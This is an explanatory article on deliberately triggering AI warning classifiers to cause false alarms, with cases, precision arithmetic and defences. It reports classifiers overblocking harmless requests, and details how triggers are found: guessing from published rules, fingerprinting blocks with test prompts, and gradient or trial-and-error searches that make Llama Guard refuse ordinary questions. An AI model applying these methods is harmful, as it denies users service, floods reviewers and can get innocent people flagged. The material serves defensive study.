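# Deliberate triggering of AI warning classifiers, and how to defend against it

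## What a warning classifier does and what it means to trigger one on purpose

A warning classifier is a model or rule that checks a message and raises an alarm if it classifies the message as dangerous or forbidden. Email providers have long used such classifiers to catch spam, and network operators have used them to detect intruders. Companies that offer AI chatbots now use them on both users' messages and the replies written by the language model. An alarm is the positive classification itself, regardless of whether it leads to an on-screen warning, a block, a refusal, or a report to a person.

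Research on attacking these classifiers has mostly studied people who try to get harmful content past them. Other people set off the alarm on purpose when the danger it looks for is absent. An alarm set off this way is a provoked alarm, and the text, image or other content that causes it is a trigger. The idea is older than chatbots. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the hypothetical example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security filter to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and turn them away. The merchant could do this without breaking into anything.

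### From message to alarm

Nearly every warning classifier gives a message a numerical score and then compares the score with a threshold. One example is SpamBayes, a spam filter that *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses as a case study. In training, SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. When a new message arrives, it combines the word scores into one score for the whole message and compares that with two thresholds. It labels the message spam if the score is above the upper threshold, legitimate if it is below the lower one, and "unsure" if it is in between.

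Newer classifiers use a neural network instead of SpamBayes's word counts, but their output is much the same. OpenAI's moderation model for software developers takes text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates the model's performance in each category with a single figure that covers all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. In tests from September 2024, the model reached 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment.

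The operator has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more dangerous messages but also flags more harmless ones. Operators commonly decide what share of ordinary traffic they can tolerate flagging, then adjust the threshold until the classifier flags that share. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the classifiers that guard Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They also tested two classifiers in sequence. The first used less compute and screened everything, and the second was more accurate and checked only what the first flagged. The first threshold could be much lower because a flag at that stage only triggered a second check, and about 10% of all traffic went on to the second classifier.

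A threshold set this way gives the intended false-alarm rate only on the kind of traffic the operator used to set it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, a 2026 comparison of such monitors, the thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless WildChat messages flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of a second harmless collection. The rate rose without any attack, because the people in the second collection wrote differently.

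Warning classifiers are built in several ways. Keyword rules match listed words or patterns. They need little computing power and are predictable, but they ignore context. Small trained classifiers, such as SpamBayes, learn from labelled examples. Some of the newest classifiers are probes, which are tiny classifiers that read the language model's internal activity while it composes an answer. Larger systems use a whole language model as the judge, either one trained for the job, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or a general model given a written policy. Most chatbots also have refusal trained into the model itself, with no separate program to raise the warning. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) describes attacks on both judges and trained-in refusals. The difference hardly matters to a user who gets no answer, but it matters to the operator, who can log a separate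 classifier's scores and adjust its threshold but has no such threshold to adjust for a trained-in refusal.

Flagging content and deciding what to do about it are separate steps. OpenAI says its flags can be used to filter the content, send it to a person for review, or take action against the account. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic block, partly because a model's refusal can itself be flagged if it discusses the harm it is refusing to help with. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer midway or hand the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes stopping an answer this way from a refusal by the model itself.

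### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

Three numbers measure how well a classifier performs. The detection rate (also called recall or the true positive rate) is the share of dangerous messages that raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that raise an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that concern a real danger. An operator can measure the detection rate and the false positive rate in advance on test sets. Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is dangerous, and people tend to misjudge this effect.

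Take a service that handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, which sounds excellent. It catches 950 of the 1,000 dangerous messages. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,000, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Of the day's 5,945 alarms, 950 are real, so precision is 16%. In symbols, with *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of dangerous messages:

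precision = *d·p* / (*d·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a small *f* produces more false alarms than correct warnings. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee another model's misconduct, guards against it by reporting precision at an assumed rate of 8% bad cases. The classifier in the example would have a precision of 94% at that rate, but the same classifier has a precision of only 16% when one message in a thousand is dangerous.

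Now suppose someone sends 5,000 extra harmless messages that all raise an alarm. The detection rate stays at 95%, but the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to about 1% if the operator counts the new messages. Precision falls by nearly half, to 950 out of 10,945 (8.7%), although the sender has added only 0.5% to the traffic.

A better classifier is no protection against this, and in relative terms it has more to lose. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives real rates to set beside the invented one: the company's first system of this kind added 0.38% to refusals of harmless queries, and its successor refused 0.05% of them in a month of live traffic. Put 0.05% into the example, leave the detection rate alone, and the same 5,000 messages do this:

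| False positive rate on ordinary traffic | True alarms | Ordinary false alarms | Provoked alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 5,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 0 | 66% |
| 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 5,000 | 15% |

Years of work on ordinary false alarms bring precision from 16% to 66%, and one persistent sender takes it back to 15%.

Tested systems can do much worse than the example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that watch for AI agents (language models that act through software tools) that an attacker has taken over. One detector did well on the usual measure: given one hijacked run and one clean run at random, it scored the hijacked one higher 88% of the time. But with the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of the runs, it raised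 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, the rate in the example above, its precision was 0.4%, meaning that about one alarm in 250 was real. The mix of harmless runs, which someone changes by provoking alarms, mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, because several detectors flagged deliberately difficult harmless runs more often than plain ones.

Provoked alarms also distort estimates of how common dangerous messages are, if those estimates rely on alarm counts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that when violations are rare, the false positive rate contributes far more to the error in the estimate than missed cases do. In the example, an operator who simply counted alarms would estimate six times the true number of dangerous messages on a normal day, and eleven times the true number with the provoked alarms added. The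 standard correction uses a false positive rate measured on a recent sample, so it fails if that sample comes from before the attack.

### Misread text and misjudged situations

Provoked alarms come about in two quite different ways.

In one, the classifier gives a high score to harmless or meaningless content. Zhang and colleagues used a program to search for short strings that would make a safeguard reject whatever request they accompanied. Nearly gibberish strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless user requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of everyday scenes too slightly for a person to notice, and four guard models that screen images rejected up to 84% of the ordinary requests that came with them. Both experiments were white-box, meaning the researchers had access to the safeguard's internal parameters.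 That is realistic for guard models anyone can download, but attackers are less likely to have such access to others. In both experiments the score is wrong, because a person who looked at the string or the photograph would find no danger in it.

In the other, the classifier identifies the text correctly but misjudges the situation. In June 2026, at least one spyware developer put a passage about nuclear and biological weapons at the top of a malicious file, inside a comment that the computer skips when it runs the program. According to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the passage seems to be aimed at AI tools that inspect files, which may stop at the forbidden request before they reach the malware. The passage does ask for help with weapons, so a high score is correct. But no one is actually requesting that help, because the analyst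 only wants to know what the file does and is examining the passage as part of the evidence.

Philosophers of language have long distinguished between using words and mentioning them, and the error here is to confuse the two. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) measured this confusion with replies that quote hateful or false statements in order to rebut them. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. This also affected moderation, where GPT-4 classified 15.8% of the rebuttals as hateful or false when it had confused mention with use, compared with 4.5% when it had not. Models have improved since, but the spyware's author evidently still thought the confusion worth exploiting two years later.

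A rough way to tell the two apart is to show the flagged content to a careful person who doesn't know its source. If the person sees nothing wrong, the classifier misread the text. If the person is alarmed but relaxes on learning that the passage is a comment in a file under inspection, the classifier misjudged the situation.

The remedies differ accordingly. When a classifier misreads a text, developers can train it on such content with the correct label, add a second model that is unlikely to make the same mistake, or make it harder to search for strings that the classifier misreads. OpenAI's developer notes describe a small example of the first remedy, used to correct an accidental error. An earlier version of the company's model had learned to associate the names of certain groups with hate. Training on 69,000 artificial sentences, some about those groups and some about random objects,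 raised its score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

More accurate detection doesn't help when the classifier has read the text correctly, and would only flag the weapons passage in the spyware more reliably. The classifier needs information about where the text came from, whether anyone is presenting it as a request, and what the system is about to do with it. Schneier on Security's account of the spyware supports this, since the trick works on tools that pass a file to a language model without clearly marking the contents as untrusted data. Gligorić and colleagues reduced errors by explaining the difference between use and mention in the model's instructions. The other half of the remedy is to keep the warning from deciding the outcome by itself. The security firm Socket, quoted in SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, noted that conventional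 malware detection kept working despite the passage.

Some triggers are harder to classify. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted documents where a question-answering system would retrieve them. Each document was written to make a harmless question look as if answering it would break a rule or hurt someone. The documents contain no gibberish and no forbidden request. The model interprets them correctly but accepts their claims because it has no reason to doubt the source, so this attack belongs with the misjudged situations.

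### Evasion and ordinary overblocking

Evasion means getting dangerous content past the classifier. People usually call this jailbreaking when the target is a chatbot. Barreno and colleagues describe evasion as breaking integrity, because its false negatives let harmful input in. Provoked alarms break availability, because their false positives keep legitimate input out. In a 2025 presentation for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev still lists availability breakdown and integrity violations as separate aims of an attacker.

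The distinction matters in practice because the usual fix for evasion makes alarms easier to provoke. Lowering a classifier's threshold, or having it cover more kinds of content, makes it harder to evade but also makes harmless content more likely to trigger it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guard models add to a chatbot's own refusals, recommends a guard that also covers images, but notes that such a guard refuses more harmless traffic and that an adversary who cannot get a harmful answer may still be able to make the system refuse ordinary requests. A good result against jailbreaks is therefore no evidence that a classifier resists provoked alarms, and may be weak evidence that it does not.

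Ordinary overblocking is a false alarm that nobody set out to cause. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model. Anthropic had knowingly accepted such errors. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of very probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway because a miss could be catastrophic. An update that August cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

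Researchers measure overblocking with collections such as XSTest, which consists largely of harmless questions that contain alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that still flags 4% of the harmless questions. Such figures help operators budget for accidental false alarms, which arrive at a fairly steady rate as long as the traffic stays the same. They are little help in predicting how many false alarms someone could cause by sending only messages that fall within the 4%.

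Overblocking also gives attackers a method that takes no technical skill, because anyone who notices that a harmless question trips the classifier can send it again on purpose. The classifier gives the question the same score whether a student sends it once or a competitor sends it five thousand times. To tell the two apart, an operator has to look beyond the message at who sends it, how often and why.

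## Who triggers alarms on purpose and what they gain

Almost everyone who triggers an alarm on purpose wants what the service does in response, so a defender's first task is to list every consequence an alarm can have and ask who would want each one.

An alarm can lead to more than a refused answer. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case in Florida in which Anthropic's monitoring software flagged a woman's conversations with Claude. An employee read them, and the company decided that they contained a credible threat against a sheriff's office and told the local police. She now faces a felony charge. Wilkins's account doesn't suggest that anyone triggered this alarm on purpose, but if a few typed sentences can lead to an arrest, someone with a grudge may want to cause one.

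For each consequence, the defender also needs to know whether the attacker sends the trigger or the victim unknowingly sends it, what access the attacker needs, and what the attacker could lose.

### Blocking another person

Someone who wants to cut another user off from a service usually can't do it from their own account, because an alarm there blocks only the attacker. The victim has to submit the trigger, and can do so unknowingly if the attacker hides it in a photograph or document and puts that where the victim will pick it up. The attacker may not need an account on the service, in which case the operator has no account to ban.

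Police officers in California tried something similar in 2021, playing pop music to keep videos of themselves off social media. Platforms such as YouTube and Instagram automatically flag uploads that contain copyrighted songs and restrict them. The Los Angeles Times' *Alameda County deputy blares Taylor Swift song during encounter with protesters* (2021) describes a sheriff's sergeant who noticed a bystander filming his conversation with a protester and started playing a Taylor Swift song on his phone. He told the bystander she could record all she wanted, but "I just know it can't be posted to YouTube". A few months earlier, an officer in Beverly Hills had played a Sublime song during a confrontation with an activist who regularly livestreams encounters with the police.

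The bystander's own recording picked up the trigger, so the sergeant needed access only to her microphone. A copyright filter that flagged the video would have identified the song correctly but mistaken the situation for piracy. The plan failed, because the protesters' group was able to post the video to YouTube and Twitter, where it passed 780,000 views within days. The sheriff's office opened an internal investigation. The sergeant had explained his motive on camera, and an attacker who hides a trigger in a document and says nothing about it runs a much smaller risk.

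Sometimes the target is a program that reads on a person's behalf, as with the weapons passage in the spyware. The malware author only has to get the file to the analyst's tool, which then reads the triggering text itself. Someone who already spreads spyware risks little by adding a paragraph to it.

### Getting another person punished

Where alarms count against an account, an attacker can try to trigger many alarms on someone else's. In the best-documented version, attackers use the complaint button on social networks. A user's complaint can lead to the same removal as a classifier's alarm. Meta calls the practice mass reporting and says the people behind it typically want to silence someone.

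In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government (Gleicher, 2021, *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*). Its members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. Many also kept fake accounts that posed as the target, then reported the target's real account as the fake one, according to a passage of Meta's full report reproduced by Hack Liberty in a catalogue of influence techniques. That July, Meta had removed a different Vietnamese group, E47, which mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to a Reuters story on FX Empire.

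Anyone with an ordinary account can do this. Attackers risk losing the accounts they report from, which matters more to those who use their real ones. Gleicher mentions no other penalty.

A chatbot or a school's monitoring software may have no such button, so the attacker has to make the trigger look like the victim's own words. This would be easy in many American schools, where programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert scan what students write on school accounts and devices, and can notify both school officials and the police. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes two Florida students who typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. A schoolmate said they "were taken away like five minutes later". In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke to her friends, and she spent the night in a cell.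 In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts.

Lurye reports no case of a student typing into someone else's account to get them into trouble, but the possibility is still worth planning for. A student would need only a minute at an unlocked laptop, and the messages would be logged under the account owner's name.

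### Wearing out reviewers, and protest

An alarm that goes to a human reviewer takes up the reviewer's time, while the sender only has to send a message. A person might trigger many alarms to hide a real case among false ones, or simply to make the service fail. A program called Stick used this tactic against network intrusion detectors as early as 2001. The attacker sends the triggers directly, needs only enough accounts to keep going, and risks losing those accounts.

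Reviewers may have little time to spare even without an attack. Keierleber (2022) interviewed eight Gaggle moderators for *Meet the gatekeepers of students’ private lives* and reported that moderators faced pressure to check 300 incidents an hour, or one every twelve seconds. One said that 99% of the flagged items were harmless, including pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War. Another was glad to see plain chatter because he could clear it at once and spend longer on the items that needed it. So a flood of obviously silly alarms may do less damage than a smaller number that reviewers have to read to the end.

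Such systems take almost no effort to trigger. Red Flag Machine, a study of the school filter GoGuardian by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, found that the filter had flagged a student for opening the Texas Driver Handbook, which mentions cocaine. The normal number of alerts can also be small. Lurye found that the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, received just over 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months, about four a day, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. Four deliberate false alarms a day would double that number and might not look unusual among so many accidental ones.

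Protesters also send floods, but they want people to notice. In the late 1990s, reports spread that the United States and four allies ran an interception system called Echelon that searched private email for suspicious words. Activists declared 21 October 1999 "Jam Echelon Day". *Global JAM ECHELON Day* (1999), a mailing-list post signed "mea culpa", passed on the call three weeks ahead. The call asked people to send at least one email containing at least fifty suspicious words, and the text preserved by Hackstory, a wiki on hacker history, assured them that they didn't need to know which words were on the real list. It also warned that people who regularly forwarded such words might attract human monitoring.

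Whether it worked is unknown. Before the event, *Spy in the sky?* (Balint, 1999) quoted a sympathetic critic of Echelon who thought the system far too powerful for a mass email to affect, and who predicted that the public would probably never learn the result. Tech Monitor later listed the day among "apparently futile" online protests. Activists repeated it in 2001, and LinuxSecurity (2001) reported that the organisers called it a success because it had raised public awareness, which the emails could do without jamming anything.

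An artist later automated the idea with *ScareMail* (Grosser, 2013), a browser extension that added a nonsense story to every new Gmail message. The stories were full of words that the US National Security Agency (NSA) might search for. Grosser didn't know the agency's list either, so the words came from a list that another department used to search social media. The program wrote a different story each time, a change that matters to defenders because a filter could not discard the messages by matching their text.

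Grosser's stated aim was to make searches useless by making them return too many results, which is an attack on precision. In the earlier example of a service with a million messages a day and a precision of 16%, precision would fall to about 6% if one message in a hundred carried such a story and every story raised an alarm. That would take many volunteers. Each needs only an email account, but they send the trigger under their own names, so their safety depends on many others doing the same. The people they write to receive the trigger without having agreed to take part.

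### Learning where the line lies

Someone who plans real misuse may first test what a classifier misses by sending messages from their own accounts and watching which ones cause a reaction. Each alarm is a risk to them because it can leave a record, so a cautious attacker will use accounts they don't mind losing. The harm comes only later, when the attacker uses what they learned.

Researchers also try to set off alarms, but they do it openly. The clearest documented case involving a chatbot's crisis alerts is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families. It tested the messages that OpenAI sends to parents when a teenager's chats suggest serious danger. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and played four invented teenagers in crisis for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. They received no alerts.

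Wider testing over several weeks produced four alerts. Two came from a test account that was sent 990 prompts, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to call for crisis resources. These alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first disclosure serious enough to call for them. A second account, tested after OpenAI launched its new mode for teenagers in August, produced the other two, each within an hour of testing on the topic.

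Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts had been linked that long and others had not, so the delay can't explain every missing alert, but four alerts are too few to establish what does. Still, with only a handful of accounts, outsiders formed a plausible theory of the rule for sending alerts and learned one actual condition from OpenAI's reply. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) brought the failure to newspaper readers that October. A research group gains this kind of publicity and risks little beyond its test accounts. Someone with worse intentions could run the same test and keep the results private.

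Curious users also trigger alarms on purpose. Once people hear that a question about protein triggers a chatbot's filter, many will probably try it. They mean no harm, and an operator who bans them loses customers without learning anything.

Some people set off an alarm on purpose because the danger is real. An article on the website of Gaggle, which sells the monitoring software, quotes the technology chief of the Cajon Valley school district. He or she believes that students who know about the monitoring write comments in their documents to get help. This is one official's impression, published by a company with a commercial interest, but it is plausible. A defence that treats every deliberate alarm as abuse would punish the students the software is meant to find.

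### A worked example: a chatbot that warns about self-harm

A chatbot for teenagers might link each user's account to a guardian's. When its classifier detected signs of self-harm, the chatbot would replace its answer with a crisis line number, and a reviewer would read the exchange. The reviewer could alert the guardian or, in an emergency, call the police. Real services come close to this. OpenAI says that a small team of trained people reviews such cases and contacts parents by email, text message and phone notification if it sees signs of acute distress. In July, Constantin (2026) reported similar plans at Meta in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*.

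The priorities below are based first on harm to the victim and then on the resources the attacker needs. The entries are judgements about the imagined service, since nobody has published counts of such attacks.

| Consequence of the alarm | Who gains from provoking it | Cost to the attacker | Cost to the victim | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police visit the home | Someone who wants to frighten or harass the teenager | A few minutes in the teenager's account; prosecution if caught | A frightening visit, perhaps an involuntary hospital stay | Highest |
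| The guardian gets an alert | A classmate or sibling with a grudge | A few minutes at an unlocked phone; little risk if the log shows only the teenager's name | Lost privacy and trust; real danger in a violent home | High |
| A reviewer reads the exchange | Someone who wants the service to fail, or a group of pranksters | Some accounts and a steady supply of messages; loss of the accounts | Other teenagers in danger wait longer | High |
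| The sender sees that an alarm went off | Someone who wants to learn which wording escapes notice | Their own account and some patience | None at first; missed warnings later | Medium |
| The crisis-line number replaces the answer | Someone who wants to interrupt the teenager's work | A document that the teenager will upload; little risk | A lost answer and some confusion | Low |

The guardian's alert ranks high even though it is only a message. One of the fictional teenagers in Common Sense Media's tests lives with an abusive father, and for a real child in that position, a false alert could be worse than none. OpenAI accepts some false alerts so that it can act early. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, it says that it may sometimes raise an alarm "when there isn't real danger" and prefers this to staying silent. That is a reasonable way to handle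 accidental alerts, but it doesn't settle how to handle people who trigger them on purpose.

The reviewer's row ranks high because a small number of provoked alarms can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each need five minutes per case, so they clear 24 cases an hour between them, and 20 genuine or accidental alarms normally arrive each hour. Ten provoked alarms an hour raise the total to 30, and the queue grows by six cases an hour. After four hours, 40 provoked alarms have created a backlog of 24 cases, and an alarm about a teenager in real danger waits an hour for review.

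## How triggers are found by probing

The simplest way for an attacker to find content that will cause an alarm is to guess from the operator's published rules. An attacker can also send messages to the live service and watch its reactions, run a search against a classifier whose internal parameters are public, or run the search on a similar model and hope the result works on the target. These methods differ in what the attacker has to know and in how much evidence the operator gets before the attack begins.

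### Guessing from published rules

Operators publish a lot about what triggers their classifiers. The standard instructions for Llama Guard 3 list fourteen categories of unsafe content, including violent crimes and elections, and when the model flags a message it also outputs the category. Someone probing the classifier can pick a category and write a harmless message full of its vocabulary. The Echelon protesters of 1999 did much the same without a list.

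Guessing works because many classifiers have learned to react to particular words. *InjecGuard* (2024) found this in detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions a language model has been given. Certain words are common in these attacks, and the detectors had learned to flag text just because it contained them. Two advanced detectors flagged a harmless sentence that contained one such word, an ordinary verb.

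Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether a word alone could cause wrongful refusals. They took harmless prompts and added either a word common in attacks or a random technical term of similar length. The attack word raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, and the technical term did not.

The researchers also found that a model may refuse harmless text that contains no suspicious words. They gave prompts containing two harmless exam questions to a version of the language model Llama 3 that had extra training against prompt injection. On one general-knowledge test, the model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the extra training, it refused 0.5% of the first and 4% of the second. Injected instructions often come late in a prompt, so the model had apparently learned to associate the end of a prompt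 with injection. Anyone who can add a harmless task to the end of another person's prompt might get part of that prompt refused.

Reported accuracy figures can hide this weakness. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on data like its training data. (F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, where 1 is perfect.) The same detector flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. Shire and Kim then tried every possible threshold on the detectors they had trained themselves, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging 10% or less of those prompts. They chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, as an attacker would, so the one-third figure does not estimate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

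Suspicious words trigger general harmful-content classifiers less often. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that when harmless prompts contained three words typical of prompt injection, Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.88% of them, Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.65% and Qwen3Guard flagged 3.54%. Granite had the highest rate, at 10.62%. This test is fairly easy for these classifiers because they mainly look for dangerous subjects, and the words came from a different kind of attack. A harmless question close to a forbidden subject, like the one about protein that triggered Claude Fable 5's filter, would be a harder test.

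Guessing leaves almost no trace before the attack, because the attacker prepares by reading. If the first guess works, the logs contain no run of failed attempts. The operator does receive the trigger, however, and a guessed trigger is usually readable, so a reviewer can see which words probably caused the alarm and that the message is harmless.

### What a block reveals

An attacker whose guesses fail can send variations to the live service and learn from the reactions. A block by a separate classifier can look the same to the user as a refusal by the chatbot's own model. Telling them apart helps the attacker search for a trigger, because content that sets off the classifier may have no effect on the model.

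Hackett and Garraghan (2026) showed in *Behind the Refusal* that an outsider can usually tell whether a refusal came from a classifier or from the language model itself. Mindgard, the security company that did the work with Lancaster University, describes the method in an article of the same title (2026). The tester first sends ten harmless prompts to learn how the service normally answers, then three sets of ten containing prompt injections, jailbreaks and toxic language. The tester then compares the wording of the responses, how long they took, and technical details such as status codes and headers. A classifier may return an unusual status code or the same stock sentence every time, and it may answer faster because the language model never started writing.

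Those forty prompts were enough to detect a separate classifier in all 162 set-ups that had one. The set-ups combined nine classifiers, six ways of presenting a block and three language models. The method never detected a classifier in a system without one. It also recorded what a block looked like in each set-up, and on 100 new prompts the tester could use that record to tell the classifier's blocks from the model's refusals with an average F1 of 98%. By comparing the three sets, the tester could also tell roughly which kinds of content the classifier flagged.

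Testers can detect a classifier even when one of the signals is hidden. A tester who used only the technical details of the web response detected 67% of the classifiers. A language model that read only the text of the replies detected 86%, but it also reported a classifier in a third of the systems that had none. Mindgard found timing the least reliable signal, because a language model with no classifier in front of it may also answer a malicious prompt briefly. Explaining a block reveals more to attackers. In an experiment in *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), attackers reached their goal 39.3% of the time when hand-written rules governed what the system explained, and 30.3% when it blocked them without explanation.

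Hackett and Garraghan wrote for testers who want to get past a classifier and did not search for ways to cause false alarms, but the same information would help with both.

The method can be detected because three quarters of its forty prompts look like attacks and are meant to set off the classifier. A limit on the number of messages would miss such a short test, but an account that sets off the classifier with most of its messages stands out from ordinary traffic.

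### Searching a classifier whose parameters are public

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a program can search for triggers, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025. They imagine a user whose software puts every question into a stored template before sending it to a language model. The attacker slips a trigger into the template, perhaps by exploiting a security flaw in the software or by offering a ready-made template for download. The user then sends the trigger with every question. AnythingLLM, a real program, works with such templates and lets people edit them on a settings page or in local files. Public records listed 46 security flaws in it, most of them involving illegal access to files.

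The goal can be written down exactly. Let *u* be a harmless question from a set *M*, *t* the original template and *g*(*t*) the template after the attacker has altered it. The sign ⊕ joins two texts, and the safeguard *f* returns 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. The attacker wants, for every *u* in *M*:

*f*(*u* ⊕ *t*) = 0 and *f*(*u* ⊕ *g*(*t*)) = 1

This means that each question passes with the original template and raises an alarm with the altered one. The first condition excludes questions that the safeguard would have blocked anyway. A trigger can be useful without working on every question, so the experiments report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmless questions that the safeguard blocks.

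A trigger also has to escape the notice of a person who looks at the template. The search therefore gives each candidate *a* a score, called the loss, in which lower is better:

loss(*a*) = *E*(*a*) + *w*₁ · length(*a*)² + *w*₂ · similarity(*a*, *a*₀)

The term *E*(*a*) is small when the safeguard is likely to output "unsafe" across a sample of harmless questions. The second term penalises length in characters. The third penalises similarity in meaning to *a*₀, the openly harmful request that the search starts from. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much shortness and harmless wording count relative to triggering the safeguard.

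The search begins with a harmful request, so the first candidate already triggers the classifier on many questions. The program then changes it a little at a time, drops versions that no longer work on enough questions and keeps the one with the lowest loss. When the classifier's parameters are public, the program can calculate which changes are most likely to push it towards "unsafe", so it wastes few attempts. Over many rounds, the program removes what a person would recognise as dangerous while keeping what the classifier reacts to. The researchers' method produced triggers averaging 40 characters, compared with 179 for an older search method.

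They tested Vicuna, an open chatbot model trained to refuse some requests, and three versions of Llama Guard. They also ran a black-box version of the search, which uses only a system's answers, on Llama Guard 3 and two of OpenAI's models. The table gives the attack success rate by the trigger's position relative to the user's question. Most figures are averages over 20 runs of the search. The questions covered general knowledge, programming, mathematics, logic and reading.

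| Target | Access | After the question | Before the question | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | White-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | White-box | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
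| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The white-box triggers for Llama Guard 3 were mostly between 30 and 40 characters long. Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the last. With the trigger at a random place in the question, the attack success rate rose from 53.5% on the first version to 83.5% on the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had paid little attention to this kind of error.

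A list of forbidden words would not have helped much. When the researchers allowed only English words, triggers of 30 characters still blocked 97.4% of questions on Llama Guard 3. When they also banned a list of toxic words, the triggers grew to 49 characters but still blocked 97.6%. The trigger's position and the question's length mattered more. The attack works less often when the attacker can't control where the trigger lands, as the last column shows. It also works less often on long questions, perhaps because the trigger makes up less of the text.

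All of these models are now old, and their percentages are a poor guide to what a current classifier would do. Access to the classifier still matters. The best results came from classifiers that anyone can download, and their operators can't watch the search because it runs on the attacker's own computer.

The first visible sign is the attack itself, when nearly all of one user's requests suddenly raise alarms and every one contains the same odd fragment. The researchers advise users who see many failed requests to check by hand each step a question goes through before it reaches the model. Someone who opened the altered template would find the fragment.

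### Running the search on a live service

Most commercial services keep their parameters private, so an attacker has to search by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues' black-box program randomly replaces, deletes and reorders words in a trigger, then counts how many harmless questions each version causes to be blocked. On Llama Guard 3 it found much shorter triggers, about 12 characters long, but the success rate was 18 percentage points lower on average.

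Even this result may overstate how well a black-box attacker would do. The program took its replacement words from a list of words the white-box search had often chosen, so it began with knowledge gained from open models. An attacker without that knowledge would probably need more attempts.

In each round, the program makes 30 new versions and tries each on 20 harmless questions, which takes about 600 messages. One published white-box search ran for 50 rounds, and a live search of that length would take about 30,000 messages. On a service with a million messages a day, these could go unnoticed if the attacker spread them over enough accounts and days.

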